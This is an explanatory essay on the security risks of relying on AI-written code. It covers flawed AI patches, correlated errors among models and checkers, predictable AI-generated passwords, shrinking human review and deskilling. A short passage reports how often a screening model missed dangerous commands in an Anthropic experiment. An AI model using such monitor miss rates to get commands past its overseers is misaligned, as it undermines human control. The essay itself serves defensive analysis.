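A model that finds a flaw may still repair it badly. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws, including ones in Linux and Chrome. The company analysed 6,080 repairs after excluding 400 in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

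| Result | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else important | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean repairs rose to 31% when the model had only correct information about the flaw, and fell to 15% when it had wrong information about the cause or how to fix it. A false explanation from an AI reviewer could therefore make a clean repair less likely, as well as waste a developer's time.

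Models probably do better on everyday repairs than these rates suggest. 1Password chose flaws that had to be fixed in several places, and it acknowledged in a later update that the test's constraints may have held the models back. Newer models may also do better. A Veracode vice president told CyberScoop that automation can easily repair some flaws, such as SQL injection, but that cross-site scripting is harder because attackers can exploit it in several ways.

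LiteLLM, software that connects company systems to different AI models, needed a security fix after release. Two of its test functions let anyone with a valid key run commands on the server, whatever their role. The April 2026 update limited these functions to administrators and allowed them to start only programs on an approved list (LiteLLM, 2026).

In November, researchers at the security company TrendAI reported that they had bypassed the repair in less than a second. According to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, the version history showed that AI had helped write the repair. TrendAI says it failed because models tend to copy common solutions, which can block one attack without removing the underlying weakness. The list of permitted programs may be an example, since it includes Python, which can run almost any code it receives. The magazine doesn't report whether the researchers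 used Python to bypass the repair.

TrendAI also examined 4,459 LiteLLM installations exposed to the internet, and 65% ran a version released before the repair. The other 35% had installed the update but were still not fully protected. Attackers had already tried to use the flaw to steal credentials for cloud services. TrendAI sells security products, and one case can't show that AI repairs are worse than human ones.

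People also get repairs wrong. SecureFlag, a company that sells security training, analysed 805,663 attempts by developers to repair flaws in its exercises. A quarter failed, according to ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed*, and about three in ten failed for access control. Some developers disabled the control they were supposed to apply, and others rewrote the code without removing the flaw.

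These were human repairs, so they don't show how often AI repairs fail. The one-quarter figure also can't be compared with 1Password's 53.9%, because training exercises are very different from complex flaws in Linux or Chrome. SecureFlag's technology chief argues that developers who can't repair a flaw can't reliably verify an AI's repair either. That is plausible if they only read the code, but they can use a good test to find a failed repair even if they couldn't have written a correct one.

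Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes an automatic version of such a test. The system applies the repair, compiles the program, runs its existing tests and reruns the input that caused the crash. If any step fails, the agent gets the error message and can try again, up to three attempts in total. This catches many bad repairs, but it may miss one that blocks only that input.

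The developer should therefore try variations of the attack, along with normal uses that must still work, as in the pair of tests for the bank's statement page. Giving scanner results to the model that writes the repair also helps. When Surikov did this, scanner findings fell by 57% on average, compared with 42% when the model had only an AI reviewer's findings and general security guidance.

A later change can also undo a repair, as *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) illustrates. A reviewer notices that a program accepts an order for −3 items. The first repair blocks negative numbers but still allows zero. A later repair blocks both, but then a change to a different function lets zero through again. A developer who tests only −3 would think the problem had stayed fixed since the first repair.

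Alenezi tested several ways of tracking repairs on artificial code histories. One rule treated a comment as resolved once the line it referred to had changed. In cases where the problem was still there, this rule was wrong about 73% of the time. Rerunning a comment's tests only when the code they depended on changed gave the same verdicts as rerunning them after every change, with 34% fewer test runs. Real projects may differ, but this selective rerunning suits any team that keeps a test for each repaired flaw.

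### What a second checker adds

Suppose a scanner misses 50% of flaws and an AI reviewer misses 40%. The share that gets past both depends on how their mistakes overlap:

**share both miss = share the scanner misses × share of those flaws that the AI reviewer also misses**

In this example, the scanner misses 50% of flaws and the AI reviewer misses 40%. If their misses are independent, the reviewer also misses 40% of the flaws that the scanner missed, so 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all flaws get through. But if the scanner also misses every flaw that the reviewer misses, 40% get through, the same as if the team used only the reviewer.

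The table applies this to the example company, which has 200 exploitable errors a year. Of the uncaught errors, 5% lead to a compromise.

| Share of the scanner's misses that the AI reviewer also misses | Flaws that get past both | Errors missed | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent) | 20% | 40 | 2 |
| 60% | 30% | 60 | 3 |
| 80% (complete overlap) | 40% | 80 | 4 |

Two checkers can also miss fewer flaws together than they would if their misses were independent, provided each is good at finding what the other misses. For example, a scanner that finds SQL injection and a person who tests access control may find mostly different flaws.

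In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the screening model judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. If their mistakes had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The model missed 12% of the commands that testers approved and only 4% of those they stopped, so some commands were probably harder for both to catch.

The six scanners in *Broken by Default* missed almost exactly the same proven flaws. Semgrep caught two, and the other five tools found no others. Buying another scanner of the same type would not have helped, but running the code or using a solver could have exposed many of the flaws.

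A model from another company may still make the same mistakes. Churilov's five models came from four providers, yet they invented 104 of the same package names. It is safer to choose checkers that use different methods or information, such as a scanner, a test that attacks the running program and a person who knows the business rules. People should also record their own findings before they see the AI reviewer's, since a clean report may make them less careful. A team can measure how often its checkers miss the same errors by giving them all the same planted errors and counting those that every checker misses.

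### Where to spend an hour of review

Automated checks can cover every change, but a team still has to choose where people should look. The best use of an hour is wherever it prevents the largest expected loss:

**loss prevented per hour = chance of a fault × detection rate × loss ÷ hours needed**

Suppose a team has 100 changes to review. Ten affect login or payments, and each of these has a 10% chance of a fault that would do 100 units of damage. The other 90 each have a 2% chance of a fault that would do 5 units. Reviewing one change takes an hour and catches 60% of faults.

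| | Login and payments | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 10 | 90 |
| Expected loss per change without review | 10 | 0.1 |
| Loss prevented by an hour's review | 6 | 0.06 |
| Loss prevented by reviewing all of them | 60 | 5.4 |

An hour spent reviewing a login or payment change prevents 100 times as much expected loss as an hour on another change, and more than reviewing all 90 of the others combined. A team with ten hours should therefore spend them all on login and payment changes, which prevents an expected loss of 60 units. Reviewing ten changes chosen at random would prevent about 6.5.

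With more time, the team should usually review the risky changes again before turning to the rest. Each risky change still has an expected loss of 4 units after the first review, so a second hour on it is the better choice if that hour catches more than 1.5% of the remaining faults. A second reviewer with a different method should easily manage that, but someone who repeats the same checks might not.

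All this depends on sorting the changes correctly. If five of the 90 "other" changes are as risky as the login changes, because they alter code that the payment system also uses, those five unreviewed changes add nearly 50 units of expected loss. Missorting is the main danger in a system like Meta's, because a confidence score of 8 out of 10 isn't a measured error rate. The team should sort changes by what the code affects, not by the agent's description of them, and review a random sample of the low-risk group. A sample of nine from the 90 has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. If the same mistake recurs every week, four weekly samples raise the chance to 88%.

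As with any single check, the loss in the formula should include what customers would lose.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also concentrates effort where it expects the most harm, but it goes by which flaws attackers are already exploiting, and it keeps a catalogue of them. In June 2026 it added the LiteLLM flaw and gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to address it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). In the expected-loss formula, this puts flaws with a high x first, where x is the share of uncaught errors that attackers exploit. A team reviewing unreleased code has no record of attacks to go by, so it has to estimate the chance of a fault and the possible loss.

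CISA's order concerns a known flaw in released software, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so it doesn't help a team choose which AI-written changes to review. A team should still follow both rules, dealing first with flaws under attack and then spending its remaining hours according to expected loss. It should also test each repair because, if TrendAI is right, an agency that met CISA's deadline by installing the LiteLLM update would still have been open to attack.

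## Estimating how dependence multiplies the damage

Dependence on AI can raise the damage from mistakes in three ways. Thousands of teams can make the same mistake, even if they spend their review hours well, because most of them use the same few models. Output can grow faster than the capacity to review it. People can also lose the skills they need to notice a mistake and recover from it. The evidence is strongest for growing output and weakest for lost skills.

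### The same mistake in many places

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of deploying a certain flaw. On average, 100 of them will have it, whether or not their mistakes are related. If the firms err independently, the actual number will usually be close to 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. If they all copy the same answer from one model, there is a 99% chance that no firm has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

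Real cases fall between these extremes, and even a slight overlap makes a large difference. With n firms, a probability p for each and a correlation ρ between any two of them:

**standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))**

A ρ of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 firms to 100.

The expected loss would be the same in every case if attackers exploited the same share of flaws, but attackers choose where to search. Suppose searching for the flaw costs $50,000 and exploiting it brings in $1,000 per firm. If every firm's code is different, searching one firm's code brings in 1% × $1,000 = $10 on average, so the attacker won't bother. If all 10,000 firms share the same code, one search brings in 1% × 10,000 × $1,000 = $100,000 on average, which is worth the cost even though the search will fail 99 times out of 100. Shared mistakes can therefore raise x in the expected-loss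 formula, just as predictable package names do.

Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

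More accurate models overlapped more, even when they came from different companies. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and other characteristics, being from the same company increased the overlap by only about 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger one.

These rates may not carry over to code. Some wrong answers on a multiple-choice test are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models will tend to choose them. The rates also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so two excellent models might have a high rate and still share far fewer mistakes than two poor ones. The 104 package names that five models all invented are more direct evidence of shared mistakes in software.

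Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, even though the firms used various models, their decisions were far from independent.

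### Passwords an attacker can guess

Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* describes a shared mistake that attackers could look up in advance. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model gave only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times.

A developer who checked such a password with a strength calculator would probably have accepted it. Several calculators rated one at about 100 bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to try. Irregular counted how often each character appeared in each position and estimated the real strength at about 27 bits, or roughly 130 million possibilities. A computer can try that many in seconds if the attacker has stolen a poorly protected password file. Even 27 bits overstates the strength, because an attacker would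 first try the password the model generated most often, which would have been right 36% of the time in this test.

Coding agents also choose passwords when they set up databases and other services, sometimes without the developer knowing that the task involves one. Small differences in the wording of a request affected whether the agents used a secure method. Asking for a "secure" database server often led to a properly random password, while a plainer request could lead to one the model had made up.

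The tests were small, and most of the password counts came from a single request sent to a model without tools. Some agents, which have tools, usually called a proper random generator. Irregular found dozens of files and pages on GitHub containing patterns typical of these passwords, including test code, but it doesn't report any attack that used them. It also sells security services to AI companies, so it has an interest in finding such problems. The passwords are good evidence that models make predictable security mistakes, but they don't show how often attackers exploit them.

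### What a central fix can reach

Sharing a model also helps defenders. When the provider corrects a mistake, every user of the updated model gets better answers, whereas 10,000 firms with unrelated mistakes would each have to find their own. Irregular's tests probably show one such correction, as Claude Code usually made up passwords itself with Claude Opus 4.5 but usually called a random generator with Opus 4.6. However, asking the agent to "suggest" a password instead of "generate" one brought back the old behaviour.

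Defenders can also use predictable mistakes. A team that knows which character patterns a model tends to produce can search its own files for them.

Updating a model changes only what it writes from then on. If an older version put a weak password in a configuration file or left an ownership check out of a bank's website, the flaw stays there until someone fixes it. Irregular therefore advises security teams to find and replace any passwords that a model may have generated.

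Replacing flawed copies takes time and staff. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that problems with distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost can delay or prevent the adoption of existing fixes. Several of them work for Irregular and disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations, but this observation fits the slow uptake of LiteLLM's repair. Suppose firms repair 5% of the remaining flawed copies each month. A year after the provider corrects the model, about 54% of the copies (0.95¹²) would still be in use. Attackers would meanwhile have learned what to look for from a public announcement of the correction.

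### More output than people can review

The most detailed evidence about volume comes from a single software company. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

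The company's total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The calculation below applies those percentages to the growth in volume.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
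|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers had more to read in each one.

The company covered much of the gap with automated review, which rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The detection rate may therefore have fallen less than the table suggests, or even risen. He et al. did not measure how many flaws human or automated reviewers caught.

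They looked for signs of lower quality and found few. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence that the company did not suddenly start releasing code that obviously failed.

The revert rate is a much weaker measure of security, because developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. Nobody would have had a reason to revert the bank's statement page, for example, because it worked for every customer who used it as intended. Less careful review could even lower the revert rate, since fewer people would notice such flaws. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug-fixing pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times the baseline, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis.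 He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes were for old faults or new ones.

The number of flaws can also grow while the rate stays flat. If the same share of pull requests contained a security flaw in both periods, the company would now be adding flaws 3.1 times as fast.

The company was keen on AI and set no spending limit on its coding tools, so He and colleagues treat the increase as an upper bound for the industry. Their more cautious estimate of the increase due to AI itself is 1.46-fold rather than 2.09-fold, but reviewers have to handle the extra work whatever caused it.

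Open-source projects provide some evidence that review can keep up. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without any human review fell to about the same level as for human work. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for the equivalent self-review of human work. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

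### Losing the skill to notice and recover

A team that does less routine review depends more on its members being able to step in when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why industrial plants can't easily rely on this. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to deal with whatever the machine can't handle. Those situations tend to be the hardest, but operators who rarely run the plant by hand get little practice for them. The first operators of an automated plant also bring skills from manual control, which their successors may never acquire.

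Her argument covers both losing a skill and failing to learn one, and recent studies test the two separately. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning by asking 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

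The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which matters for anyone who has to find faults in AI-written code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

Scores within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant. The researchers identified six patterns of use. In three, people asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking about the problem, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Participants chose their own way of working, though, and each pattern covered only a handful of people, so prior ability could explain some of the difference.

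The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap lasts. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people with an assistant to skip learning the library. Because the library was new to everyone, the experiment shows that people learned less with AI, not that they lost skills they already had.

Studies that cover longer periods of practice or other tasks also give mixed results. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available, but they may have been weaker to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those listed on teams for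 two major international contests. The difference may be that people who practise seriously use AI to support their practice, while others use it to avoid practising.

The best-known evidence that experts lose existing skills comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection system. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

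That drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so changes in the season or in the mix of patients could have caused part of it.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

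The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people go back to working unaided. Their trial could also have missed a modest decline, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a drop of up to about 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated a drop of about 31% in the odds of finding an adenoma. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but the study included only six doctors.

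None of these studies tested whether people could find a software vulnerability, investigate a break-in or restore a system, so they don't show that developers who depend on AI lose these skills. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign developers to work with or without an assistant for several months, then measure how many planted security flaws each group caught unaided. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the wider question of how AI affects people's skills is also open, because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and usage records, which cover many people, don't show what they have learned.

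### When several factors move together

The expected-loss formula, N × e × (1 − d) × x × L, shows how the three effects can combine.

| Effect | Factors it can change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes | Higher x and L | One search gives an attacker many targets, and many victims need help at once |
| Growing output | Higher N and lower d | People accept more outputs and have less time to check each one |
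| Lost skills | Lower d and higher L | People miss more errors and take longer to recover |

The example company began with 10,000 outputs a year, a 2% error rate, a 50% detection rate and $50,000 lost per compromise. Attackers exploited 5% of the uncaught errors. Suppose the company doubles its output, its detection rate falls to 40%, attackers exploit 10% of the uncaught errors, and slower recovery raises the loss per compromise to $75,000. The table adds one change at a time. The doubled output resembles the increase per developer at the company He and colleagues studied. The other changes are invented.

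| Change | Errors missed | Compromises | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5 | $250,000 |
| Output doubles | 200 | 10 | $500,000 |
| Detection rate falls to 40% | 240 | 12 | $600,000 |
| Attackers exploit 10% | 240 | 24 | $1,200,000 |
| Each compromise costs $75,000 | 240 | 24 | $1,800,000 |

No factor more than doubles, but the expected loss is 7.2 times as high. If the company estimated the effect of each change separately and added the four increases to the original loss, it would predict a loss of $925,000, about half the expected loss when all four changes happen together. The company also gets twice as much work done, but the expected loss per output still rises from $25 to $90.

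Better models and checks can offset much of this. If the error rate halves to 1% and automated checks raise the detection rate to 80%, the company misses 40 errors and suffers four compromises. Its expected loss is $300,000, or $15 per output, even with the more active attackers and slower recovery. Heavy dependence can therefore be safer per output than light dependence if accuracy and checking really improve enough.

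A company that uses yearly averages may still underestimate its loss, because checking tends to weaken when output is highest. Suppose it uses 4,000 outputs in a quiet half-year and catches 70% of the errors, then uses 16,000 in a busy half-year and catches 30%. With a 2% error rate, it misses 24 errors in the first half and 224 in the second, or 248 in total. If it used the simple average of the two detection rates, 50%, it would estimate only 200. The company should therefore measure its detection rate in busy periods as well as quiet ones.

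An average also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. An average of 24 compromises a year might mean about 24 every year if errors are independent, but none for nine years and 240 in the tenth if they come from one shared flaw. A company with the staff and money to handle only 24 a year would be overwhelmed in the tenth.

### Preparing for a failure

Because a central fix doesn't repair code already in use, a company needs an inventory of where it relies on AI output. For each important system, the inventory should record which tool and model version contributed, when, what it produced and who is responsible for it now. It should cover passwords, configuration files and automated decisions as well as code. When someone discovers that a model tends to produce a particular flaw, the company can look up where to check for it.

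The company that He and colleagues studied labels the pull requests it attributes to AI. These labels help, but they can be incomplete, and they don't show whether anyone reviewed the code. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer look at. The inventory is a good place to record that code.

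A company also needs a way to cancel stolen credentials, release an urgent repair, restore a database and do other critical work without its usual assistant. Another company's model can help during an outage, but the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it may repeat the first model's mistakes. A written procedure that a person can follow with ordinary tools is a better backup. For creating passwords, the backup is a password manager or the computer's own random generator. The person following the procedure needs access rights that the agent doesn't have, and the company should test the procedure before an emergency.

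People can follow it only if they have kept up the skills it requires. Bainbridge suggested giving operators regular periods of manual control, or practice on a simulator where that isn't possible. A software team could similarly practice finding planted flaws and restoring a test system without AI, and record how long each takes. New developers should also do some of their ordinary work unaided, or at least ask the assistant to explain its code, since the developers who did so in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned more.

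Nobody knows how often such practice is needed, but a company can work out when it would pay for itself. If 20 people each practise for eight hours every three months, at $60 an hour, the practice costs $38,400 a year. In the example company's original situation, with five compromises a year, it would have to cut the loss from each compromise by $7,680, or about 15%, to cover its cost. With 24 compromises a year, it would have to save only $1,600 on each, or about 2%.
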